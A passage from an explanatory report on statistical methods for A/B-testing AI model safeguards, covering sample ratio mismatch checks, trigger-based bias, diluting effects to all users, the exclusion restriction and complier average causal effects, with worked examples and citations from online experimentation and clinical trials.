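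In the safeguard arm, a warning drives away half of the high-risk group and protects nobody. That leaves 150 incidents among 199,850 engaged users, or 0.075%. The warning appears to have prevented a quarter of incidents, and the difference would be statistically significant. The two arms differ by only 150 engaged users, a smaller difference than chance alone would usually produce.

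## Tests for unequal engagement and what they miss

A log can't show which users would engage in only one arm, but it does show how many engaged in each. If the arm has no influence on engagement and the company split users equally, the two arms should have about the same number of engaged users. Online experimenters check this with the sample ratio mismatch test:

1. Count the users who engaged in each arm, n1 in the safeguard arm and n0 in the control arm.
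2. Multiply the total by each arm's planned share to get the expected counts, E1 and E0.
3. Compute χ² = (n1 − E1)²/E1 + (n0 − E0)²/E0.
4. Look up the p-value, which is the probability of a χ² at least this large if only chance were at work. (The reference distribution is chi-squared with one degree of freedom.)
5. If the p-value falls below a threshold set in advance, stop and find the cause before looking at the outcomes.

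*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) gives this formula for triggered experiments at LinkedIn. With an equal split, it reduces to (n1 − n0)²/(n1 + n0).

In Case 1, where a warning deterred 500 high-risk users, the arms have 2,000 and 2,500 engaged users against an expected 2,250 each. That gives χ² = 55.6, and chance would produce a value at least that large less than once in ten trillion tests. In Case 2, both arms have 2,500 engaged users, so χ² is zero and the test detects no imbalance, although the bias is larger than in Case 1.

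A threshold of 5% would raise a false alarm in one of every 20 sound experiments, so companies that run thousands of experiments use stricter ones. Datadog, a software company, sets the threshold at 0.1% in its testing product. Microsoft uses 0.05% and doesn't show a team its results until the experiment passes the test.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide on experimentation specialist Lukas Vermeer's website, shows what the check can catch. In a real test with an equal split, the log had 9,463 visitors in the control arm (the old page) and 7,681 in the treatment arm (the new page). The conversion rate, or share of visitors who did what the site wanted, was 2.48% for the old page and 2.51% for the new one. But the new page took about five seconds longer to load, which affected the tracking. If none of the missing visitors converted, the new page's true rate was 2.04%, about 18% worse than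 the old page's.

### How common mismatches are

*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan, Gupchup and colleagues, 2019) examined a year of Microsoft's A/B tests and found a mismatch in about 6%, the best-known figure. According to a 2019 talk on the website of VWO, which sells testing software, that figure is based on a p-value threshold of 0.001. Chance would then produce a mismatch in only about 0.1% of experiments, leaving about 5.9% with a real fault. The speaker added that 10–15% is usual for teams new to experiments.

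Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that about 10% of LinkedIn's triggered experiments "used to suffer from bias", but they didn't give the period or the threshold. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't show how much triggering adds to the problem, though they do describe bias as particularly common in triggered analyses.

*Experimentation Platform at Zalando* (Huang, 2021) reported a higher rate at the online fashion retailer, where a mismatch affected at least 20% of past A/B tests. This appears to be the latest published company-wide rate, so all three figures predate today's AI assistants. They also exclude any imbalance too small for the mismatch check to flag.

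### Causes that affect triggers

According to Spotify's *sample ratio mismatch*, a guide from its testing platform, randomisation is rarely at fault, and most problems arise after assignment. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, which builds on Fabijan and colleagues, sorts the known causes by the stage at which they arise, from assigning users to analysing the logs. The table lists some causes that can unbalance a trigger. The LinkedIn examples come from Chen and colleagues, and the eBay example from Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*. The search engine example is hypothetical.

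| Cause | Example | Equivalent for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger comes too late | A search engine logs users once results load, and the new version takes 300 milliseconds instead of 30 | Logging engagement when the checked advice appears |
| The treatment changes who qualifies | LinkedIn tested job recommendations on people not looking for work, and better ones made some start looking | Testing only users whom a classifier currently rates as low-risk |
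| Logging stops after repeated exposure | LinkedIn stopped logging members who had seen a promotion often enough | Not logging users who have already seen a crisis banner twice |
| A linked experiment changes who arrives | LinkedIn hid the price on one page, which changed who reached the redesigned checkout | Giving the safeguard arm a more prominent button as well |
| A redirect fails | eBay sent only the test group on to a new service, and some of those requests failed | Sending only the safeguard arm's requests through another server |

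A safeguard could easily have the same repeated-exposure fault. LinkedIn's code first checked whether a member had reached the limit on views of the promotion and, if so, exited without logging anything. Only members who had seen the promotion could reach the limit, so only the treatment arm lost log entries. Counting members from the experiment's first day would have kept them in the analysis, but LinkedIn usually starts with a small share of its traffic and can't always do this.

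The lost members tended to be the most active ones, which usually made the promotion look worse than it was. With a crisis banner, the lost users would be those who most often talk about harming themselves, so the safeguard arm would look healthier even if nobody had benefited. LinkedIn fixed the problem by checking and logging the member's arm before checking the limit.

Wong and colleagues recommend running the test separately on allocated, activated and triggered users to find where a mismatch begins. A mismatch at activation suggests the download is too large, while a mismatch at the trigger suggests a slow feature is changing what users do. Chen and colleagues also count users from a second log that doesn't depend on the experiment's code, such as ordinary page views. If page views match across the two arms but triggers don't, the experiment's logging is probably broken and the company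 can recount. If page views differ too, people probably behaved differently in the two arms, and better logging won't fix the mismatch.

### How many users can go missing unnoticed

Suppose the warning in Case 1 deters only 130 of the 2,500 users who would engage without it. Their risk is 20%, everyone else who engages has a risk of 5%, and the warning protects nobody. The control arm then has 144.5 expected incidents among 2,500 engaged users, or 5.78%, and the safeguard arm has 5% among 2,370. The mismatch test gives

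χ² = 130²/4,870 ≈ 3.5

This is below 3.84, the value needed to fail the check at the 5% level, so a useless safeguard passes while appearing to cut risk by 0.78 points.

In a test of this size, the false benefit of 0.78 points is still hard to distinguish from chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.65 points. With ten times as many users, the false benefit would stay the same, but the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points and χ² would rise to about 35, so both the false benefit and the unequal engagement would be easier to distinguish from chance.

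With a strict threshold, though, the false benefit can become statistically significant before the test detects unequal engagement. If the proportions stay the same, the difference typically becomes significant at the 5% level with about 6,600 engaged users in the control arm, but χ² doesn't reach Microsoft's threshold until there are about 8,700. The gap is much larger when the danger is rare. In the earlier example, where a warning drove away 150 high-risk people out of 200,000 engaged users, the false benefit was already significant, but χ² was only 0.06. Reaching Microsoft's threshold would take about 43 million engaged users per arm.

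A company can make the test somewhat more sensitive by also using the number of users it assigned. With 10,000 users per arm, the 130 missing users lower the engagement rate from 25.0% to 23.7%. Comparing those rates gives a χ² of about 4.6 (p = 0.03), so the experiment fails the test at the 5% level. The gain is small when few users engage. At a 5% engagement rate, χ² rises by only about a twentieth.

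Checking every day raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. Nie and colleagues compared methods on 519 long-running eBay experiments. Even at a 1% significance threshold, the ordinary chi-squared test raised 719 false alarms in 14,517 daily checks of sound data. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checks and ignores very small differences between the arms, raised 16. Both tests found about 48% of the mismatches. But Nie and colleagues counted any difference of more than 1% between the arms as a real mismatch, whatever its cause, which favours the sequential test because it ignores small differences.

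That tolerance suits a shopping site better than a safeguard. For an equal split, the formulas of Nie and colleagues imply that the test cannot raise an alarm as long as the safeguard arm has at least 98% as many engaged users as the control arm, however large the experiment. The missing 2% could include most of the people at high risk. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides a sequential test of the exact planned split. A company can check the results at any time without inflating the false-alarm rate.

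### Comparing the people who engaged

Counts don't show who engaged, so an analyst should also compare the engaged users in each arm on traits recorded before the experiment. Suppose the company already knows which users have mentioned a long-term illness. They make up 60% of the high-risk people whom the warning deters and 20% of everyone else. In Case 2, where the counts matched exactly, 28% of engaged users in the control arm have mentioned such an illness, compared with 20% in the safeguard arm. With 2,500 engaged users per arm, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

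The same comparison is less sensitive when only 130 users go missing. Ill users then make up 22.1% of those who engage without the warning and 20.0% of those who engage with it (p = 0.075). Comparing the share of ill users who engage gives a clearer result. If 20% of the never engagers are ill too, each arm has 2,052 ill users, of whom 26.9% engage without the warning and 23.1% with it (p = 0.005). Among other users, engagement hardly differs. Testing only the group that the safeguard is most likely to put off removes much of the noise from people it doesn't affect.

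Analysts also need to allow for the number of comparisons. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025), the researchers tested the split on each of nine days and compared eight pre-experiment measures each day. At the 5% level, those 72 comparisons would produce 3.6 false alarms on average. None of the 72 was significant after the researchers corrected for this. But the correction makes each comparison less sensitive, so a company with a particular worry, such as losing ill users, should name that comparison in advance.

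### When people first engage

Comparing the dates of first engagement can reveal a problem that the totals don't show. If a warning makes people hesitate for a week before they try the health feature, the arms may have equal counts at the end of the month but very different daily counts. A gap that starts on one date may be the result of a software release.

Chen and colleagues separate users who trigger for the first time from those who return. When LinkedIn improved its "People You May Know" recommendations, returning users were out of balance from the second day, because the new recommendations made people come back more often. If first-time users balance and returning users don't, counting everyone from their first trigger should remove the mismatch. If first-time users are also out of balance, the cause is in the code or something that happened before the trigger, and a later starting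 date won't remove it.

### Experiments with two identical arms

In an A/A test, both arms get the same product, so any systematic difference between them must come from the randomisation, the logging or the analysis. *Taxonomy Of Causes* gives the example of a service that divided users into a thousand buckets and mistakenly gave the control arm 499 instead of 500. The paper's suggestion that A/A tests would quickly reveal such a fault holds only for a very large product, because so small a gap needs about 12 million users before χ² typically reaches Microsoft's threshold. The fault is also mostly harmless, since the missing bucket is a random one.

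An A/A test for a safeguard should include the trigger and every filter that the real analysis will use. It can then show whether the log misses users more often in one arm. But it can't show whether the safeguard changes who engages, because both arms are treated the same. The arms also have to be identical in how they log users. *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that extra logging in one arm may make the system record more of that arm's users.

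### Outcomes among people who never engaged

If the arm doesn't affect who engages, and the safeguard doesn't affect people who stay out of the feature, non-engagers should have the same outcomes in both arms. In Case 2, non-engagers have 75 incidents per 7,500 users in the control arm (1.0%) but 170 per 7,500 in the safeguard arm (2.3%), because the safeguard arm's non-engagers include the people deterred by the warning. The company can detect the swap from this comparison even if it knows nothing about its users' health.

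*Network experimentation at scale* describes a similar routine at Facebook for experiments that assign whole groups of connected users. Analysts first test whether the treatment changes how many people in a group trigger. If it doesn't, they compare outcomes between treatment and control among untriggered people in groups where someone else triggered. They drop untriggered users only if neither test finds a difference. Otherwise they keep everyone in any group that had at least one triggered user.

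Engaged users can still be comparable between trial arms when non-engagers differ. For example, a notice on the home screen might make people more careful without changing whether they press the button, which would leave the mITT estimate sound.

The check can also pass when the estimate is wrong. If the people deterred in Case 1 became as safe as other non-engagers once they left, the rate among non-engagers would be 1% in both arms, but the mITT estimate would be as biased as before.

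### Why passing every check is not proof

Because each user is in only one arm, identical data can come from very different groups of people. Here are two invented tests, again with 10,000 users per arm.

| Users per arm | Incidents, control arm | Incidents, safeguard arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Test A** | | |
| 2,500 always engagers | 125 (5%) | 125 (5%) |
| 7,500 never engagers | 75 (1%) | 75 (1%) |
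| **Test B** | | |
| 2,000 always engagers | 80 (4%) | 100 (5%) |
| 500 control-only engagers | 45 (9%) | 5 (1%) |
| 500 safeguard-only engagers | 5 (1%) | 25 (5%) |
| 7,000 never engagers | 70 (1%) | 70 (1%) |

In both tests, each arm has 2,500 engaged users with 125 incidents and 7,500 other users with 75 incidents, so the mITT estimate is zero. This is correct for Test A, but in Test B the safeguard raises always engagers' risk of an incident by a quarter. If the two one-arm groups also have similar recorded traits and engage on similar dates, both tests pass every check, and adding more users would not help distinguish them.

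Recording more traits would make such a coincidence less likely, but the company can't record every trait. Someone who has never told the assistant about their distress looks like any other user in the log. The company can rule out Test B only through the timing rule, by keeping everything that could influence users the same across arms until the first press.

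## From engaged users to all users

Keeping the arms identical until the first press makes the mITT estimate valid, but only for always engagers. A company deciding whether to launch a safeguard usually wants to know its effect on all users, including the majority who never press the button. Extending the estimate to all users requires a second assumption, the exclusion restriction.

If nobody engages in only one arm, every user is either an always engager or a never engager. The effect on all users is then a weighted average:

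overall effect = π × (effect on always engagers) + (1 − π) × (effect on never engagers)

where π is the share of users who engage. Hesser (2020), in *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence*, divides the effect of online therapy in the same way, between people who take the treatment and people who don't. The mITT analysis estimates the effect on always engagers, and the log gives π. The exclusion restriction lets the analyst drop the rest of the formula, by assuming that the safeguard does nothing, on average, to never engagers.

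The assumption that never engagers have the same risk in both arms can hold without the assumption behind mITT, that the arm doesn't influence who engages, and vice versa. In Case 1, the never engagers had a 1% risk in both arms, but the mITT estimate was badly wrong because a warning deterred 500 high-risk users from engaging.

### The dilution formula

Under the exclusion restriction, the overall effect is the effect on engaged users multiplied by the share of users who engage. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Microsoft, write this as

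Δoverall = Δtriggered × (Ntriggered / N)

where Δ is an effect and N a number of users. They prove it for additive metrics, which are totals that an analyst can split into triggered and untriggered activity, such as searches per user or harmful replies per user. The proof adds up the effect over all N users. Users who never trigger contribute nothing, and neither does anything that triggered users do outside the feature. What remains is Ntriggered × Δtriggered, and dividing by N gives the formula.

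An analyst who counts only what happens inside the feature will miss any harm that moves to the ordinary chat, as in Case 1. Deng and Hu found that keeping only the sessions that triggered gave more precise results than keeping all of a user's sessions from the first trigger onwards. For a safeguard, the extra precision is rarely worth the risk of missing harm elsewhere.

In the next example, the safeguard also affects people who never engage. The safeguard arm's home screen has a line about a second model that checks health advice. The line doesn't change who presses the button, but some people who never press it conclude that the ordinary chat is checked too, and they follow bad advice there.

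| | Users per arm | Incidents, control arm | Incidents, safeguard arm | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always engagers (mITT) | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 80 (4%) | −1 point |
| Never engagers | 8,000 | 80 (1.0%) | 96 (1.2%) | +0.2 points |
| All users (ITT) | 10,000 | 180 (1.80%) | 176 (1.76%) | −0.04 points |

The mITT analysis correctly estimates that the safeguard lowers engaged users' risk by 1 point. Multiplying that by the 20% of users who engage gives a predicted fall of 0.2 points overall, or 20 incidents. The true fall is only 4 incidents, because a small rise in risk among the 8,000 people who never engage adds 16. If their risk had risen to 1.25%, the safeguard would not have reduced incidents overall, but the mITT estimate would still be −1 point.

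Comparing users who never engage between the arms, as experimenters often do, would probably not reveal the problem. A difference of 80 incidents against 96 has a p-value of about 0.23, and a test would need about 53,000 users per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Deng and Hu ran a similar check on untriggered sessions in three search-engine experiments and got p-values of 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55. They accepted the assumption on grounds of simplicity, while admitting that no test can prove it. Their experiments had 28 to 40 million users each, so a sizeable hidden effect was unlikely, but the same p-value from 10,000 users per arm is much weaker evidence against such an effect.

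If the exclusion restriction holds, the percentage reduction in incidents among all users equals the percentage reduction among engaged users multiplied by engaged users' share of control-arm incidents. In the example, the safeguard cuts engaged users' risk by 20% of its starting value, and these users have 100 of the 180 incidents in the control arm, so total incidents would fall by 11%. Multiplying by the 20% of users who engage would give 4%, which is too low because engaged users have a disproportionate share of incidents.

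### Why rates need a different formula

Companies often measure rates, such as harmful replies per conversation. They calculate the rate for each user and then average over users, so that a few heavy users don't dominate. To dilute an effect on such a rate, analysts often multiply it by both the share of users who engage and the average share of an engaged user's conversations that reach the feature. Deng and Hu show that this is wrong, using an example about search times that is adapted here to harmful replies.

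| | Conversations | Conversations in the health feature | Harmful replies prevented there | Fall in the user's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| User 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

The average fall is 1.3 harmful replies per conversation. The shortcut multiplies the average fall inside the feature (3) by the average share of conversations there (30%), which gives 0.9. This is too low because the user who benefits more also has the larger share of conversations in the feature. If the falls of 5 and 1 were swapped between the users, the true average fall would be 0.5, but the shortcut would still give 0.9.

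The correct formula applies each user's own share before averaging:

Δoverall = (1/N) × Σ (share of user i's conversations in the feature × effect on user i's rate there)

where the sum runs over engaged users. This formula also requires that the safeguard not change how many conversations people have. Someone with 4 harmful replies in 10 conversations has a rate of 0.4. If refusals lead them to open 10 more chats, with no fewer harmful replies in total, their rate falls to 0.2 and the safeguard appears to have halved the problem. Deng and Hu recommend avoiding a rate when the treatment changes its denominator. Harmful replies per user would be a better measure here because it's additive.

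The corrected formula can also be noisier than a plain comparison of all users. In two of the search experiments, where a third and two-thirds of users triggered, its variance was 17% and 49% higher. Deng and Hu prefer to start from the all-user comparison and use untriggered activity to adjust for chance differences between the arms. In the three experiments, applying this adjustment to users from their first trigger cut the variance by 36% to 96%. But like dilution, the adjustment relies on the exclusion restriction. If the safeguard changes untriggered activity, the adjustment also removes part of the real effect.

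### How a safeguard reaches people who never engage

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls the exclusion restriction a strong assumption that researchers must defend case by case. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) consider it implausible when a treatment can affect the outcome by routes other than the one being studied. For a safeguard, the timing rule removes most of those routes. If the arms are identical until the first press, never engagers use the same product in both arms throughout the test, so the safeguard can affect them only through other people. The home-screen notice in the example breaks the timing rule, though by luck it did not change who engaged.

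Research on false news suggests that such a notice could make people too trusting. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw warnings on six of the 12 false headlines, and a control group saw none. The warnings made people somewhat less likely to believe the headlines that carried them. But the warning group judged the remaining headlines to be more accurate than the control group did, apparently because some people took the absence of a warning to mean that a fact-checker had approved the story.

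In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, Pennycook and colleagues found the same pattern in what people were willing to share. The pattern disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clear that unmarked headlines were unchecked. Explaining the labels may not be enough, since the effect persisted despite an explanation of the labelling policy, according to a research summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). A company could similarly mark ordinary chat replies as unchecked, but the analogy is loose because these experiments measured belief and sharing rather than harm, and their participants saw the warnings themselves.

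A notice that a second model reads health conversations may also deter some users from mentioning symptoms anywhere in the product, including places the model never checks. Hesser gives a related example from therapy trials, in which people who are offered treatment and don't take it feel demoralised by missing an opportunity that people in the control arm never had.

Studies of offers and reminders suggest that these side effects can occur but don't always. *Direct and Indirect Effects based on Changes-in-Changes* (2019) tested whether assignment to job training affected depression among people who would never attend, and found no significant effect. The results were more complicated in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (2000), in which Hirano, Imbens and colleagues reanalysed data from a flu-shot experiment on 2,893 patients, some of whose doctors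 had received reminders about the vaccine. The reminders raised the share of patients vaccinated from 19% to 31%. In the reminder group, 7.8% of patients later went to hospital with respiratory problems, compared with 9.2% of the others.

If the reminder worked only through the vaccine, the shot cut hospital visits by about 8 percentage points among patients who got it because of the reminder. But Hirano and colleagues also allowed the reminder to affect patients who would have had the shot anyway. The reminder appeared to cut those patients' hospital visits by 5.3 points, and the estimated reduction among patients vaccinated because of the reminder fell to 3.7 points. Both figures are very uncertain. Perhaps the reminder prompted doctors to vaccinate earlier or to give other advice.

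Never engagers correspond to the patients who would not have had the shot with or without the reminder. Hirano and colleagues thought the reminder probably had no effect on these patients, because their doctors didn't consider them at much risk. A later reanalysis, *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016), found no sign of an effect on them. Hirano and colleagues' reasoning doesn't apply well to an AI assistant, because someone who never opens the health feature may be asking serious health questions in the ordinary chat.

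Effects can also spread between users. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomised 219,052 Twitter users when they first tried to send a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. Users in one arm saw a prompt suggesting that they review the reply before posting it. Over six weeks, these users sent 6% fewer offensive replies than the control arm. The tweets that had triggered a prompt also drew fewer offensive replies from other people, who may never have seen a prompt themselves.

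A safeguard could instead shift harm to other users, for example if a user who is refused help asks a friend to make the request. Suppose it prevents 20 incidents among engaged users in the safeguard arm, but 10 of them reappear among friends, who are equally likely to be in either arm. Each arm gains 5 incidents, so the difference between the arms is still 20, although the safeguard prevented only 10 overall. ITT doesn't detect this displacement either, because it also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on another user's arm. To measure it, the company would have to assign groups of connected users to the same arm.

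Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an invitation or a new button may have side effects, but leave them to routine monitoring. That may be reasonable for a travel site. *Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions* (2019), which applies its method to studies of microcredit and cash transfers, treats the effect of assignment on people who stay untreated as worth estimating in its own right. This approach is better for a safeguard, because any false reassurance it gives them is a harm the company caused.

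### Outcomes that exist only for engaged users

Some measures are undefined for most users. For example, a company might want to know what share of each user's crisis conversations its assistant handles well. For a user who never has such a conversation, the share is zero divided by zero. An ITT analysis needs an outcome for every user, so it can't be done with this measure, and collecting more data can't help because no data are missing.

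Trial statisticians have the same problem with patients who die. A cancer trial may measure quality of life after a year, but a patient who died in month six has no quality of life to measure. Heinrich and colleagues note that this is a problem for the treatment policy strategy, which uses everyone's outcome whatever happened to them. Comparing only the survivors in each arm isn't fair either because, as with telecare, the treated survivors may include very sick patients who would otherwise have died. A drug that saves lives can therefore appear to worsen quality of life. Jiang and colleagues list this problem, called truncation by death, among those that principal strata are used to address. The usual estimand is the effect on patients who would survive in either arm.

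The same distortion can make a safeguard look better than it is. In this invented test, a new model is more cautious from its first reply, and 50 of the people in greatest distress stop telling it about their problems.

| | Users with a crisis conversation | Handled well, control arm | Handled well, safeguard arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have one in either arm | 150 | 120 (80%) | 105 (70%) |
| Would have one only in the control arm | 50 | 0 (0%) | No conversation |
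| **Observed share** | 200 control, 150 safeguard | 120 of 200 (60%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |

The share appears to rise by 10 points, although the new model does 10 points worse on the same people's conversations. Counting users without a crisis conversation as zeros would give every user a value, but it would treat having no crisis the same as having one handled badly. The company could instead count badly handled conversations per user, which is correctly zero for people who had none. That count falls from 80 to 45, but this is misleading too, because the 50 people who went silent may be no safer.

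An outcome measured outside the conversation, such as a wellbeing questionnaire sent to every user, avoids this problem. It also lets the company study a more useful group. *Causal Vaccine Effects on Post-infection Outcomes in the Naturally Infected* (2026) considers everyone who would catch a disease without the vaccine, including people the vaccine protects completely. The equivalent group here is everyone who would have a crisis conversation in the control arm, including the 50 who went silent.

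The share of conversations handled well is a sound measure if a user's arm can't affect which conversations count. Suppose both arms use the same model and the safeguard only adds a step after a classifier first detects a crisis. The analyst can then compare how the assistant handles that first conversation. The mITT estimate has to be the primary one because this measure has no ITT version. Dilution still works for the number of conversations handled well. If 200 of the 10,000 users in each arm have a first crisis conversation and the safeguard raises the share handled well by 10 points, it adds 20 well-handled conversations per 10,000 users.

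### Choosing the effect to fit the decision

*Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* separates trials that ask what happens when doctors offer a treatment from trials that ask what the treatment does to people who receive it. Deciding whether to launch a safeguard to everyone is like the first case, so it requires the effect on all users. Deng and Hu make the same argument about choosing between features. A safeguard that cuts risk by 1 percentage point for 2% of users prevents 2 incidents per 10,000 users, while one that cuts it by 0.1 points for everybody prevents 10. If a team reports only triggered effects, the first safeguard will look ten times as effective as the second, even though it prevents one-fifth as many incidents.

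Schultzberg and Ankargren advise using triggered results mainly to learn the direction of an effect, not its size. This is good advice for rates, but it is too cautious for an additive metric when the arms are identical until the trigger, because the effect can then be scaled to all users by simple multiplication.

A team deciding whether to keep improving a safeguard needs to know whether it works when people reach it. Hesser reanalysed a trial in which 309 people received an online treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, either with or without exposure therapy. Only 55% of those assigned to the full programme reached the exposure therapy. The effect of including it was 0.42 standard deviations among everyone and 0.76 among those who would reach it if assigned to it. The second figure is called the complier average causal effect. A therapist who judged exposure therapy by the first figure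 would seriously underrate it.

Showing that a safeguard does little harm is a different task, which trial statisticians call testing for non-inferiority. The company sets a margin, the largest deterioration it would accept, and the safeguard passes if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. Suppose the margin is a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of users who report an unhelpful answer. The share is 10% for everyone in the control arm, and the safeguard raises it to 15% for the users who engage, who are 2,000 out of 10,000.

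| | Control arm | Safeguard arm | Rise (95% confidence interval) | Within the 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users (ITT) | 10% | 11% | 1 point (0.2 to 1.8) | Yes |
| Engaged users (mITT) | 10% | 15% | 5 points (3.0 to 7.0) | No |

The safeguard passes only because 8,000 users never encountered it. The company might be justified in accepting that average when deciding whether to launch, but it could not honestly claim that the check leaves its health advice about as helpful as before. To apply the same standard to all users, it would have to multiply the margin by the engagement rate, reducing it from 2 points to 0.4. It should set the margin for engaged users before the test and check separately for reassurance and deterrence among users who never engage.

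Dodd, Carpenter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing efficacy in non-inferiority trials with non-adherence to interventions*, warn against relying on agreement between two analyses. They simulated trials based on REMoxTB, which compared four-month tuberculosis treatments with the standard six months and allowed a margin of 6 percentage points. When patients missed doses more often in one arm, both ITT and an analysis limited to patients who took most of their doses were often biased, sometimes in the same direction. Both analyses could then lead researchers to accept an inferior treatment. Dodd and colleagues were estimating the effect if every patient had taken every dose, so their results aren't evidence against using ITT to measure what happens after launch. Their warning still applies to a company that presents matching ITT and mITT results as proof that a safeguard is harmless.

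Analysts disagree most about which effect a test should report as its main result. The case for ITT is that it needs no assumption about never engagers and includes any harm to them. Heinrich and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency recommends the treatment policy strategy for patients who stop treatment in trials of depression drugs. They expect the same strategy to suit online therapy, where people choose their own dose. But Hesser argues that ITT can misdirect research by hiding what a treatment does for people who use it. Hirano and colleagues add that ITT isn't always the cautious choice. In their data, it could exaggerate the vaccine's benefit because the reminder itself seemed to help patients.

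Much of this disagreement goes away when the arms are identical until the first press and users have little influence on one another. ITT and diluted mITT then estimate the same overall effect, and diluted mITT is usually more precise, so it makes sense to present mITT as the main result and report the diluted figure beside it. When everyone in the safeguard arm can see or hear about the safeguard, ITT should be the main result, even if it is imprecise.

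In the home-screen example, the diluted estimate of −0.2 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.46 to 0.06, while the ITT estimate of −0.04 would have one of about −0.41 to 0.33. The diluted estimate's interval is narrower but centred on the wrong number. The ITT interval is so wide that a test of this size can't establish whether launching would reduce harm. If the notice isn't essential, the company can move it inside the health feature and rerun the test, which would make the exclusion restriction much easier to defend. If the company plans to launch with the notice on the home screen, it needs a larger test with the notice in place.

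## Designs and estimates for when exclusion is biased

Dropping users who never engage can bias the estimate when the safeguard needs a notice that users see before they engage, or when the log doesn't show which control users would have engaged. The company can then redesign the test or estimate the effect in another way. Redesign is usually better, because each alternative estimate needs an assumption that the company can't confirm from the log.

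### Assigning the arm at the first press

The simplest fix is to randomize users later. If the system assigns an arm only when a user first presses the button, the arm cannot affect who presses it. The analyst then has no one to exclude, so ITT and mITT become the same comparison.

In Case 1, where a warning turned 500 high-risk people away, mITT showed a false benefit of 3 points. Suppose the company had instead randomised people as they reached the entrance and kept those who turned back in the analysis. Each arm would have had 2,500 people and 200 incidents, and the estimate would correctly have been zero.

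Late assignment may not be possible when an intervention takes time to prepare, as in FLO-ELA. A safeguard that requires a download has the same problem, but the company can avoid it by sending the file to everyone in advance and switching the safeguard on for half of those who press.

Late assignment can't measure anything that happens before the press. In Case 3, a notice drew 500 high-risk people into the health feature, where the second model's check prevented 25 incidents among them and 20 among always engagers. A test that randomises at the press has to show the notice to everyone or to no one. If no one saw it, the test would measure only the 20 prevented incidents among always engagers. Showing it to everyone would capture all 45, but control users would have read about a check they weren't getting. Either version would also miss any false reassurance among people who never press.

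Randomising twice recovers most of this. The first randomisation decides who sees the notice. The second happens when a user first presses the button, and decides whether the second model checks that user's advice. Comparing all users by their first assignment gives the notice's effect on everyone, and comparing users who pressed the button by their second assignment gives the effect of the check. The notice has to be true for everyone who reads it, so it could say that the company is testing a second check on some health advice.

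### Giving controls a neutral version of the entrance

If the company has to assign arms early, for example because it assigns whole workplaces, it can give the control arm the same entry point without the active part. MIST2 did this with its placebo. In the health-advice test, both arms could see the same notice about testing and wait equally long for a reply.

A neutral version of the entrance makes the two groups comparable only on the features it copies. In Case 1, a blank screen with a "continue" button would give control users the same extra click and delay as the warning. It would not deter the 500 high-risk people, because it lacks the message that turned them back. The method therefore works when the part under test comes after the entrance, but not when the entrance itself is the safeguard.

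Comparing the warning with a blank screen also leaves out any effect of seeing a screen at all. If a blank screen makes people pause and cuts their risk from 5% to 4%, and the full warning cuts it to 3%, the test would estimate a reduction of 1 percentage point, although launching the warning would lower risk by 2.

Kahan and colleagues judge two trials, COPERS and SWAP, unsuitable for mITT. To identify the people willing to come, COPERS could have invited its controls to a group meeting with no advice on pain. But this would have changed the trial's question by comparing the course with a meeting instead of with usual care, and company alone may help people in pain. SWAP's researchers could more easily have invited everyone to a first weight-loss appointment and revealed the programme on arrival.

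For an opt-in safeguard such as a trusted contact, a neutral version would be dangerous because users would believe that someone would be alerted if they were in trouble. The company could instead ask for volunteers, tell them that half will start a month later, and then randomise. The result would apply only to people willing to accept the delay.

### The complier average causal effect

When only the safeguard arm's log shows who took part, the analyst can still estimate the complier average causal effect (CACE), which is the effect on people who take the treatment if and only if they are assigned to it. The estimate uses the average outcome in each arm, with everyone included, and the share of the safeguard arm that took the treatment.

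Emsley demonstrates the calculation with an invented trial in which 180 of the 235 people assigned to treatment took it. The analyst observes every figure in the treatment row below but only the last figure in the control row, and infers the others.

| | Would take the treatment if offered | Would not take it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment arm | 180 people, average 14.25 | 55 people, average 13.10 | 235 people, average 13.98 |
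| Control arm | about 168.5 people, average 15.79 | about 51.5 people, average 13.10 | 220 people, average 15.16 |

1. Because chance decided the arms, about the same share of controls, 77%, would have taken the treatment. That is about 168.5 of the 220.
2. Under the exclusion restriction, controls who would not have taken the treatment average 13.10, like the 55 people who declined it.
3. For all 220 controls to average 15.16, the would-be takers among them must average 15.79.
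4. The CACE is 14.25 − 15.79 = −1.54.

Dividing the ITT difference (13.98 − 15.16 = −1.18) by the share who took the treatment (0.766) is a quicker way to get the same answer, −1.54.

Comparing the 180 takers with all 220 controls would give only 14.25 − 15.16 = −0.91. The control group includes the 23% who would have declined, and they score 2.69 points lower than the would-be takers. Including them lowers the control average by 0.63 points, the difference between −0.91 and −1.54.

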